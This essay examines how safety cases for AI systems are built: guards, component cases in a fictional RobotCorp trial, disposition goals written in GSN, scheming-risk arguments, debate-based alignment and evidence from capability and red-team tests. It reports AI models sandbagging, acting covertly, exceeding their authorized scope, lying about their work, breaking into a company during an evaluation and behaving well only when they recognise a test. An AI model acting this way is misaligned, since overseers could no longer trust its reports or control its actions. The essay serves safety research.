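Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer a safety argument that depends as little as possible on the model. They say that testing alone can't give very high confidence, so engineers must thoroughly understand the parts that safety depends on. An earlier version of the paper described near-complete understanding as infeasible for AI. A later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), argues that assurance should aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

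The usual method is to add a guard, a simpler part that checks the system's behavior as it runs and intervenes when necessary. A guard on a nuclear reactor can monitor a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, and act if they leave the safe range, without needing a detailed model of the core. A guard on a drone could block sudden changes of direction from a learned flight controller. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends keeping machine learning out of guards because it could make their behavior impossible to verify.

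Guards work best when checking an output is easier than producing it. The force a robot applies is easy to measure, but no comparable measurement shows whether an answer about virology would help a terrorist, and judging this may take almost as much expertise as writing the answer. A developer might use a second AI model as the guard, but the two models may share faults, as an agent and its monitors can.

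Aviation also gives a reason for caution about the rest of the system argument. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the failures behind modern aircraft accidents came from requirements that didn't deal with every hazard, and that none came from a failure to verify that the implementation met its safety requirements. In the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Moving the argument from the model to the system therefore makes it depend more on writing requirements that deal with every hazard, the step that has failed most often even in an industry with long experience of it.

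The developer of a general-purpose model often can't do that step because it doesn't know the environment. Bloomfield and Rushby leave the step to the application's builders and ask which claims about the model would help those builders most.

### A customer tries to reuse a developer's case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) reports a trial of this approach. Over 12 weeks, a small team worked on a safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write the software for its robots, which share a workspace with people.

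DeepMind had already argued that its model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, because the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. RobotCorp hoped to use this as a component safety case, an argument about one part of a product, which a customer can include in the argument for the whole product. The team used CAE, but a GSN module could serve the same purpose.

The reuse failed because DeepMind's claim covered deployment inside Google, where DeepMind could assume that its own oversight was in place. Barrett and colleagues write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment", and conclude that the supposed inability argument was really a control argument. The harm thresholds also differed. They took DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp could not accept a loss above $10 million or a single death.

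RobotCorp also inherited the doubts about DeepMind's argument. Of the 18 defeaters that the team listed for its whole case, 11 concern the inability branch. They include these:

- The tests of situational awareness were narrow and had no protection against sandbagging.
- The human results used for comparison were noisy, and the comparison reversed on two of five tasks.
- Tools, memory and accumulated context could give the agent stealth abilities that the tested model lacked.
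- An AI might cause harm without stealth, or through strategies that no human would use.

The team plans to remove the inability branch and has withdrawn an assumption that oversight designed for human employees would work equally well on an AI. The replacement claim is that RobotCorp's checks catch at least a share *E* of deliberately planted bad changes before they enter the product, without too many false alarms. The imagined attacker writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and can spread an attack over many changes. If bad code gets through, physical limits that the robot's software can't override provide further protection.

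This was useful engineering because the new claim doesn't assume that a reviewer can outwit the agent, so four of the ten doubts about oversight no longer applied. But *E* has no value yet, and the team still has to gather the evidence for the new controls. The decision therefore changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep funding the work. The trial is stronger evidence that a system argument can help a company work out what to build than it is that the resulting system would be safe.

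The risk budget is also unfinished. RobotCorp wants the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000, but the team gives no derivation for that figure. Half of this allowance is for harm without human malice, and half of that, 1 in 40,000, is for scheming. The draft then assigns the full 1 in 40,000 to scheming through product code, which leaves nothing for an agent that attacks RobotCorp's own finance systems. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet divided the allowance between these routes.

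They also report that frontier developers do not currently supply component safety cases. They did not survey developers, and the trial tested only one published case, but it shows why the lack of component safety cases matters. They want developers to state the conditions under which their claims hold, describe known failures and routes of attack, and publish capability results for an identified version of the model. This would give downstream engineers much of what McDermid and colleagues hoped they would receive.

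### Harm before there is a customer

RobotCorp's argument starts when the company receives the model, which is too late to cover harm during testing or the theft of the model's parameters. McDermid and colleagues compare this theft to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. They say engineers still need a systematic way to explore the effects of such events on AI systems.

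METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. An argument about the whole system could cover such a break-in if the developer treated its test environment as a system in use, with guards and a list of outsiders it might harm. Bloomfield and Rushby advise drawing system boundaries widely, which supports this approach.

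### Cases that expire

A safety case can also go out of date when the model changes. Habli and colleagues call for dynamic safety cases, which change along with the system and its setting, and cite work by Cârlan and colleagues (2024) on such cases.

RobotCorp's draft shows how this might work. Its claim about code checks applies to only one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't merge it into the product until the new combination passes the checks. This works only if the supplier tells RobotCorp about every change to the model.

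A system argument has an advantage when the model changes, because some of its evidence stays valid. A new model version could invalidate every behavioral test, but it wouldn't change a physical limit on the robot's force. The case still has to cover code already in customers' robots. Suspending the agent doesn't remove that code, so RobotCorp would audit the affected products and recall them if necessary.

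### One model in thousands of settings

The amount of work is a harder problem. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel or only to the rear axle. Analyzing the motor for every arrangement was harder than analyzing it in one car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses, and McDermid and colleagues consider traditional, largely manual safety analysis unworkable at that scale. Many people also use such models directly, so no downstream company writes a safety case for their use.

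Bloomfield and Rushby suggest studying representative applications in detail. This would help with common uses, but it could miss a risk that is small in each setting and large in total. Suppose 10,000 companies each met RobotCorp's target with a risk of 1 in 10,000 over three months. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one unacceptable harm in that time would be about 63%. If the companies shared a model, the risks might not be independent, and many systems could fail together. McDermid and colleagues give the example of booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. They want a national AI regulator to look for such risks, since a shipping regulator has neither the authority nor the staff.

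Developers could save their customers much of this work by supplying a claim about the model that holds in every setting. A true inability claim would be enough, but Barrett and colleagues expect such claims to fail for the most capable models. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face attack. They suggest arguing instead that the model won't cause harm in any setting because it is aligned, but they know of no safety case that does this. The top goal of such a case would have to be a disposition claim.

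## Can a claim about a model's dispositions be stated as a goal?

"The car starts braking within 0.5 seconds of detecting an obstacle" works well as a GSN goal because it is clearly true or false. It specifies an event, a response and a time limit, so an engineer can tell from the recording of a test run whether the car met the limit. "The model does not deceive its users" looks similar on a diagram, but it doesn't specify when the model has a chance to deceive, what counts as deceiving, or whether one lie in a million conversations makes the claim false.

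Claims about a car's braking and a model's honesty both cover untested situations. Nobody can test a car with every obstacle on every road, for example. Engineers can generalize from braking tests because they know what affects brakes, such as heat and wear, and because brakes work the same way on a test track as on a road. Nobody has a comparable list of what makes a model more or less honest. The test is also part of the model's input, so it can change the behavior it is meant to measure.

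### Masked and vanishing dispositions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) distinguishes "conventional" dispositions, such as fragility, from "canonical" ones that specify a trigger and a response, such as the disposition to break when struck. "Honest" and "aligned" are conventional, so a safety author has to rewrite them in canonical form before stating them as goals.

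On the simplest account, an object is disposed to respond in a certain way to a trigger if and only if it would respond that way if the trigger occurred. One could then discover any disposition by applying the trigger. Three kinds of counterexample show how this can go wrong:

- A disposition can be masked. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material doesn't break when struck. Similarly, an agent may try to open a forbidden file and fail because a permission system blocks it. A list of the files it opened would show nothing wrong.
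- A disposition can vanish when triggered. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a sorcerer who will make a fragile glass unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. A model's parameters usually stay fixed during a test, so the parallel is loose, but the text it reads can change how it behaves for the rest of a session. A scenario that mentions an audit may suppress the behavior that the testers are looking for.
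- Something else can mimic a disposition. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but someone who hates the sound it makes might tear it apart whenever it is struck. An agent could likewise seem to ignore its limits because a faulty tool told it that the user had approved.

Philosophers disagree about whether a glass wrapped in packing is still disposed to break when struck. One of Lewis's suggestions is to say more specifically that the glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing. Someone writing a safety argument can be similarly specific, without settling the philosophical question, by stating in a context element whether a goal is about the model alone or the model with its safeguards. RobotCorp's trouble with DeepMind's safety case came from a claim about a model with its safeguards.

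### Turning "stays within scope" into a goal

A claim about a coding agent that works on a company's software might be "The agent stays within the scope its user authorized". This claim needs several additions before anyone can test it.

Most tasks give the agent no reason to exceed its scope. If it stays within scope while renaming a variable, we learn very little about its dispositions. The goal therefore needs to specify a trigger, such as a situation where an action outside the agent's permissions would help it finish a permitted task. For example, the agent might be stuck because of a bug in another team's code and then find a password that would let it fix the bug.

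The behavior has to be visible in a log. For example, the goal could state that the agent does not attempt an action outside its written permissions unless the user approves it first. The word "attempt" deals with masking because it includes actions that a safeguard blocks. In a discussion of OpenAI's 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training, the blog thezvi similarly argues that a misalignment incident should count as soon as there is an intent or attempt, even if something prevents it. The written permissions also need a rule for actions they don't mention. Otherwise the agent could take "get the tests passing" as permission to rewrite the tests.

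Truthful reporting should be a separate goal, since an agent can exceed its permissions and admit it, or obey them and lie about its results.

No number of tests can show that the agent never makes an unapproved attempt, so the author has to choose a maximum rate. Suppose the limit is one attempt in 10,000 triggering situations. If the agent does a million tasks a month and one in 50 contains a trigger, that limit allows two attempts a month. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is an unwanted edit, but deleting a customer's data would need its own, much stricter limit.

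The goal also has to state the range of deployments it applies to. Results from one-hour coding tasks would not cover an agent that works for a week or can spend money, and results from tests with cooperative users would not cover users who try to persuade the agent to exceed its limits.

Finally, the goal needs a period of validity. Balesni and colleagues point out that all alignment arguments rest on the assumption that nobody will later undo the model's good behavior, for example by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples). Like RobotCorp's claim about code checks, the goal should therefore lapse when the system changes. It should also lapse after a fixed time, because people will find new uses for the agent.

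With these additions, the goal and its subgoals might look like this:

- Goal G1: For three months, or until the system in C1 changes, the agent attempts unapproved actions outside its permissions in at most 1 in 10,000 triggering situations.
  - Context C1: the model version, instructions, tools and safeguards, with the permitted tasks and users.
  - Context C2: the written permissions and the definition of a triggering situation.
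- Strategy S1, beneath G1: extend the test results to deployment.
- Goal G2, beneath S1: The logs record every attempted action, including blocked ones. Solution: tests of the logging system.
- Goal G3, beneath S1: The agent made no unapproved attempt in 30,000 test situations with a trigger. Solution: the test report.
- Goal G4, beneath S1: The test situations represent the triggering situations in deployment. Undeveloped.
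- Goal G5, beneath S1: The agent behaves in deployment as it does in comparable tests. Undeveloped.
- Goal G6, beneath S1: Nobody changes the system in C1 without withdrawing the claim. Solution: release controls.

Engineers can support G2, G3 and G6 by ordinary means, although G3 is expensive. About 30,000 clean results would support the rate in G1 with 95% confidence, if the tests were a random sample of real triggers. Engineers can only partly support G4. The developer could copy test situations from records of real work, but those records don't include what users will ask for in the future. SMIRK's developers had the same difficulty with real roads.

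Nobody knows how to close G5. Balesni and colleagues discuss it in terms of honeypots, which are staged opportunities for a model to misbehave. A model with bad aims might behave well in a honeypot because it recognizes the test, because it thinks the opportunity is real but not worth the risk of getting caught, or because it acts on good opportunities so rarely that testers never see it happen. Evidence that the model can't recognize honeypots addresses only the first possibility.

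For example, a model that misbehaved at one good opportunity in 10,000 would have a 90% chance of passing 1,000 honeypots without a failure. Over 100,000 real opportunities, it would misbehave about ten times. It could still satisfy G1, but its few attempts might do far more damage than the same number of careless mistakes, because it would save them for situations where they achieved something. A rate limit is therefore an adequate safety goal only if the author can also limit the damage from each violation.

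The pump argument can treat the physician's prescription as an assumption because the hospital checks prescriptions separately. An author could also draw G5 as an assumption, but nobody else is checking it.

### A release that failed on dispositions

In September 2026, OpenAI made a release decision about almost exactly this claim. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes acted without asking the user's permission and used external tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done.

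Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off. The problem wasn't a lack of ability. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard.

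The trigger in G1, an obstacle in a permitted task, gives a model the chance either to give up or to go beyond what the user allowed. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles could easily reward both persistence and overreach, unless the people grading its work can tell them apart.

OpenAI could justify withholding the model more easily than it could have justified releasing it. If a model oversteps often enough in tests, the claim that it rarely oversteps is probably false, even if G5 hasn't been established. A good result would still have left G4 and G5 open. Disposition tests can therefore help justify stopping a release even when they can't support a full safety case.

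In her public remarks, Jain gave no rate for "the bar" and did not define the triggering situations, so an outsider can't write her standard as a GSN goal. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is clearer, because a developer can run the same tests on both models. But a comparative goal supports a safety claim only if the older model was acceptable, and Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulation. Small declines can also add up over several releases if each model only has to be about as good as the last.

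OpenAI's guidelines, as thezvi quotes them, call safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The guidelines ask developers to test alignment, track whether models recognize or game evaluations, and run worst-case stress tests. These measures would produce evidence for G3 and some evidence about G5, but a safety case would also need the numbers and definitions in G1.

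### Why inability claims came first

Balesni and colleagues avoid relying on disposition claims. They write the risk from scheming as a product:

P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

The whole product is small if any one term is small enough, which gives a developer several ways to argue:

| Argument | Term it makes small | Role in the safety case |
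|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability: the model can't plan and hide a scheme | P(can scheme) | Core |
| Harm inability: the model lacks the skill to do serious harm | P(unacceptable outcome \| will scheme) | Core |
| Harm control: safeguards would stop the harm | P(unacceptable outcome \| will scheme) | Core |
| Alignment via evaluation: testers would have caught scheming | P(will scheme \| can scheme) | Support only |
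| Alignment via training: the training is unlikely to produce a schemer | P(will scheme \| can scheme) | Support only |

Only the two alignment arguments are about a disposition. Balesni and colleagues don't let a case depend on them because researchers have little agreement about how to make a strong alignment argument, or whether one is possible.

A developer can also check an ability test for sandbagging by training the model on half of the dangerous tasks and then scoring it on the other half. If the model still fails, it probably can't do the tasks, provided the training examples were good enough and the model can't resist the training. This check doesn't work for disposition tests, because training the model to behave well on half of the honeypots would change the disposition that the other half was supposed to measure.

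In the worked example, both inability arguments fail, and the developer relies on control instead. The automated monitors miss 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of the attacks that the monitors flag, so about 1.5% go undetected. Half of these fail because of the agent's own mistakes, which leaves a risk of about 0.75%. The numbers are invented, but control is attractive because the calculation already assumes that the agent will attack. The developer can therefore treat P(will scheme | can scheme) as 1 and needs no claim about the agent's dispositions.

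More capable models make this harder to do. Monitors can look for schemes in a model's written reasoning, but a more capable model might disguise that reasoning or do it without writing anything down. Balesni and colleagues also know of no reliable way to show that the red team is better than the model at defeating the safeguards, a problem that Clymer and colleagues raised. If a model can scheme and nobody can show that the safeguards would hold, the terms for ability and harm may both be close to 1. The risk would then be roughly P(will scheme | can scheme), the term supported by the weakest arguments.

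Alignment via training might eventually help. Researchers would look for features of training that produce signs of scheming in weaker models, where scheming is easier to detect, and developers would avoid those features. The argument assumes that researchers have examined most of the features that matter and that their results apply to stronger models.

### Dividing honesty into subclaims

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed published attempt at an alignment argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They describe it as the first sketch whose central evidence is theory about training instead of test results. This partly answers Feakins and colleagues, who want safety cases to cover training as well as the finished model.

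The hypothetical system is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send questions to an offline data center, where the agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. They then reset the data center. The main fear is sabotage, such as faked results. (A second copy of the model answers developers' questions but can't run code, and needs its own argument.)

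The developer trains the agent through debate. A "prover" supports its answer with subclaims, an "estimator" assigns a probability to each, and a simulated human judge settles the final points. The designers want honesty to be the best strategy for both players. The argument then has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the players close to a global equilibrium, where neither could expect a noticeably higher reward by playing differently.
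2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

| Subclaim | Proposed support | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| **Training:** players with realistic computing power can reach the equilibrium | A mathematical proof | Whether such players exist for this type of debate |
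| Training has settled | Shrinking gains from further training; a rough check of the outputs | Little |
| It has settled at a global equilibrium and not a merely local one | Results from simpler games; evidence that the players are not avoiding good strategies | No robust method for getting that evidence |
| **Honesty:** the debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate would | A proof for the chosen debate rules | Arguments whose flaws neither player can find |
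| An exhaustive debate gives mostly true answers | Theory; trial debates; tests of the simulated judges | Human bias; truths that are hard to defend by step-by-step argument |
| Small approximations don't change those answers | None yet | The whole subclaim |
| **Deployment:** errors don't increase | Continued training on the same reward | Mainly the setup, such as what counts as one action |
| **Tolerance:** sabotage takes at least *Z* bad actions | Analysis of possible attacks; repeated debates that check each paper | Subtle sabotage over many runs; new skills gained in deployment |
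| The agent can't take *Z* bad actions in one run | A calculation from the error rate | Coordination between runs |

Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques don't make this a strong argument. They see a major gap in the evidence against "exploration hacking", in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies during training so that the training won't reinforce them. Experiments on debate have also given mixed results. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but researchers have not reproduced this benefit when the debaters knew little or nothing more than the judges.

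The division is still better than a single claim about scheming. G5 concerns whether a model would behave the same way in a situation it had never faced. Buhl and colleagues instead ask whether the model could have earned a higher reward in training. That question is better defined, though nobody can yet answer it reliably.

Buhl and colleagues also make honesty easier to measure by defining it as giving correct answers. This changes the claim, because an innocent mistake now counts as dishonest and a true but misleading sentence counts as honest. They recognize that debate might miss such misleading statements and are looking for other methods to catch them.

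The claim about tolerance needs more than a low average error rate. Suppose a run has 2,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about 1 in 20,000. If the agent can save its errors for particular runs, it could make ten in every fifth run with the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors are as harmful as possible, so the 1 in 20,000 figure would be hard to defend. They rely on the resets to stop separate runs from coordinating, but accept that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

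Their formula for total harm also suggests that the claim should expire. For *T* decisions, the loss compared with an aligned system grows at most in proportion to

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and *k* is the delay before retraining. The second part comes from errors that training never removes. It doubles when the number of decisions doubles, so a setting that is safe enough for a month may not be safe enough for ten years.

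The sketch works only where a few errors can't do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues call such a setting low-stakes and say that their claims about deployment and tolerance both fail outside it. A setting where an agent has access to a customer's systems may not be low-stakes. If the agent exceeds its authorized scope by deleting the only copy of a database, retraining the agent afterward will not restore the data.

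## What can red-teaming and behavioral tests support?

In GSN, a test report is a solution, and its value as evidence depends on the goal above it. In the argument about the coding agent, the report was nearly conclusive evidence for G3, which covered only the 30,000 test situations, but much weaker evidence for G1, the claim about deployment.

Tests can refute inability claims more easily than they can support them. A model that completes a hacking task once is able to do it, but a failure may be due to a poor test. To argue inability, the developer therefore also needs the first section's claims about realistic tasks, elicitation and sandbagging.

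### From a test score to a claim about cyber risk

*Safety case template for frontier AI* sets out these claims in detail, and an author could redraw each as a GSN goal. Goemans and colleagues begin with risk models that each combine a type of attacker, a kind of attack and a target. The attacker in their example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. They ask whether the model could help this person match a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

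Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks that they can set and score safely. Goemans and colleagues choose capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver finds a piece of text hidden in a practice system. From the test result upward, the argument runs roughly as follows:

| Step | Claim | What the step also requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model scored below apprentice level in one test | The evaluators ran and scored the test correctly |
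| 2 | The model can't reach that level in this kind of test | The testers brought out its full ability, and it did not sandbag |
| 3 | The model can't reach that level on the proxy tasks, however someone uses it | The kinds of test cover the ways an attacker could use it, such as building an agent |
| 4 | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level against real infrastructure | The tasks predict real performance, and the pass mark matches what apprentices can do |
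| 5 | The model poses no unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack | The risk models include the easiest routes to harm |

The steps need different kinds of evidence. A second reviewer can check step 1 from the logs. Step 4 needs experiments with people, because evaluators must know how data analysts and apprentices score without the model. Goemans and colleagues note that study volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly. Step 5 can fail because governments keep some methods of attack secret.

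For step 2, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the model's instructions, tools and training on a practice set of tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. The effort needed depends on the attacker. A state might train the model on a private collection of software weaknesses that no evaluator has. Goemans and colleagues would allow for this by setting a cautious pass mark, so that somewhat better performance in the real world would not yet be dangerous.

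Elicitation can change test results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports tests that limited models to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Within this limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, the model also solved the sixth every time. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and says that it understates what they can do. A score under the limit is therefore good evidence for a goal about the rate of progress but poor evidence for an inability goal.

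### Tests that models no longer fail

By 2026, inability claims like the one in the template no longer held for the strongest models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The template's argument requires a model to fail at apprentice level, two levels below expert.

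Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three.

A model's failure in a simulation may reveal little about what it can do. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A developer who cited the result under the goal "The model cannot attack industrial systems" would therefore have given that goal little support. The newer version completed the whole simulation in three of ten attempts.

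These results don't establish that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. A developer could try limiting the inability argument to defended networks, but it would need harder tests to support that claim, and AISI was still developing such tests in May. The template remains usable for weaker models, but for the strongest ones a developer has to rely more on safeguards or on the model's dispositions. Test results then have to support a claim about how rarely something goes wrong.

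### What 3,000 clean trials show

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of situations, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The fifty failed hacking tasks from the first section support only the claim that the model would complete fewer than about 6% of similar tasks. With one failure in 3,000 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the developer would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to one in 1,000.

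The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials are 100 small variations on each of 30 scenarios, and every variation gives the same result as the original, the developer has only 30 independent trials and the limit is nearly 10%.

It also assumes that the trials represent deployment, which can fail in at least four ways:

| Problem | Assumption that fails | What happens to the limit of one in 1,000 |
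|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | The model performs as well in the test as it can elsewhere | It applies to the model's performance in the test, and its real ability may be much greater |
| Evaluation awareness | The model behaves in the test as it would in deployment | If the model recognizes 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about 300 trials count, and the limit rises to one in 100 |
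| Adversarial users | Real inputs are like a random draw from the test inputs | It no longer applies, because attackers look for the inputs that fail and reuse them |
| Changed tools | The deployed system is the one the developer tested | It applies only to the old system |

Even an attacker with no skill at choosing inputs is more likely to succeed with more attempts. If each attempt has an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%.

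An author can draw each of these assumptions as a GSN goal beside the test result, as G4 to G6 did for the coding agent, but this does not make the assumptions any sounder. Some may now deserve more attention. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 answered questions after learning that a high score would stop its deployment. The released version misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% for a version from late in its capability training.

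That scenario gave o3 an obvious reason to underperform, so it doesn't show that the model sandbagged in ordinary tests. But it is enough reason to treat "the model does not sandbag" as a goal that needs evidence. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's tests of situational awareness lacked this evidence.

### A thirtyfold fall in covert actions

The study of deliberative alignment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Feakins and colleagues cited, shows what a large set of behavioral tests can and can't establish about a disposition. The researchers used covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, as a stand-in for scheming (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

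The researchers used deliberative alignment to train versions of o3 and o4-mini on rules against deception, then measured covert actions in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built the environments independently of the training, with different methods and for different uses.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
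| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two rows strongly support the goal "The training reduced covert actions in these tests." They also give some support to the claim that the effect carries over to new situations, since the test environments differed from the training ones. They don't support a claim that o3 would act covertly in only 0.4% of comparable situations in deployment. Deception fell by only about half in the conversations closest to ordinary use. OpenAI cautions that comparing this result directly with the other rows would be misleading because the evaluation used a different method.

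Simple ignorance of the rules doesn't seem to explain the remaining cases. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the models sometimes acted covertly while correctly citing the rule against it. The Decoder also reports that deceptive actions increased again when the researchers trained a model further for performance alone. This increase is a practical reason to let a goal like G1 lapse when the system changes.

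The most serious problem is that the tests may have changed the behavior they measured. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. When the researchers removed such thoughts, covert actions increased, and when they inserted them, covert actions decreased. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. The anti-deception training had also made the models more aware of tests, so part of the thirtyfold fall may come from that awareness rather than from better dispositions.

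Schoen and Nitishinskaya later traced some of this awareness to o3's capability training, which came before any safety training. Over part of that training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model had not trained on alignment environments, so developers can't prevent the problem just by keeping their alignment tests out of the training data.

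### How well newer models recognize tests

Figures for newer models are hard to interpret. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples. The figure for a version of GPT-5.5 was 43%. The newer model may recognize fewer tests, or it may recognize them without mentioning it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the same ambiguity when they tested whether o3 would falsify a log. Between late capability training and release, misbehavior fell from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%, and written reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may still have the wrong reasons and no longer write them down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on how to distinguish these possibilities. Probes of a model's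 internal states are one possible source of evidence.

Another approach is to ask models directly whether a transcript comes from an evaluation or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It scored each model by the chance that the model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

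These scores measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, but only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on the choice of real transcripts. In one experiment, all the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

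A score of 0.89 leaves many mistakes, so a model like Opus 4.6 would probably mistake some tests for real use, and its behavior in those tests would be informative. But a model could avoid detection without classifying every situation correctly. It could behave well in any situation that might be a test and misbehave only in situations unlike any test. Because the score is an average over all transcripts, it does not rule out this strategy.

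Li and colleagues want developers to report how recognizable each benchmark is as a test, alongside its results. In a GSN argument, that figure could be a solution under G5, the goal that the agent behaves in deployment as it does in tests. The figure would often be evidence against that goal. Three of the leading models classified transcripts from a subset of the benchmarks as evaluations more than 83% of the time on average.

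### When a red team finds nothing

Red-teaming is a search for failures, so its attempts are not a random sample. If a red team makes 3,000 unsuccessful attempts, the 3/*n* rule gives no limit on how often real attackers will succeed, because those attackers may try different things. AISI describes a red team's failure to find problems as negative evidence, and says that trusting this evidence requires positive arguments that the team was capable and had good incentives.

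A reviewer might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a set of safeguards has a serious flaw. If the red team would find such a flaw 90% of the time and finds none, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 9%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. The report would say "no serious flaw found" in both cases, so the reviewer needs separate evidence of how likely the team was to find a flaw.

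Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, include this evidence in their argument. Their attackers are novices, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. One of their claims is that members of the red team are on average more competent than these novices, and have competitive resources and good incentives. With their related claims about the exercise, the side argument might look like this in GSN:

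- Goal R1: If the safeguards had a flaw that a novice could exploit, the red team would probably have found it.
  - Context C1: the definition of a novice, the version of the safeguards and the length of the exercise.
- Strategy S1, beneath R1: argue over the team's skill, access and incentives, and over how closely the exercise matches deployment.
- Goal R2, beneath S1: The members are better at evading safeguards than novices are. Solutions: hiring records; the share of deliberately planted flaws that the team found.
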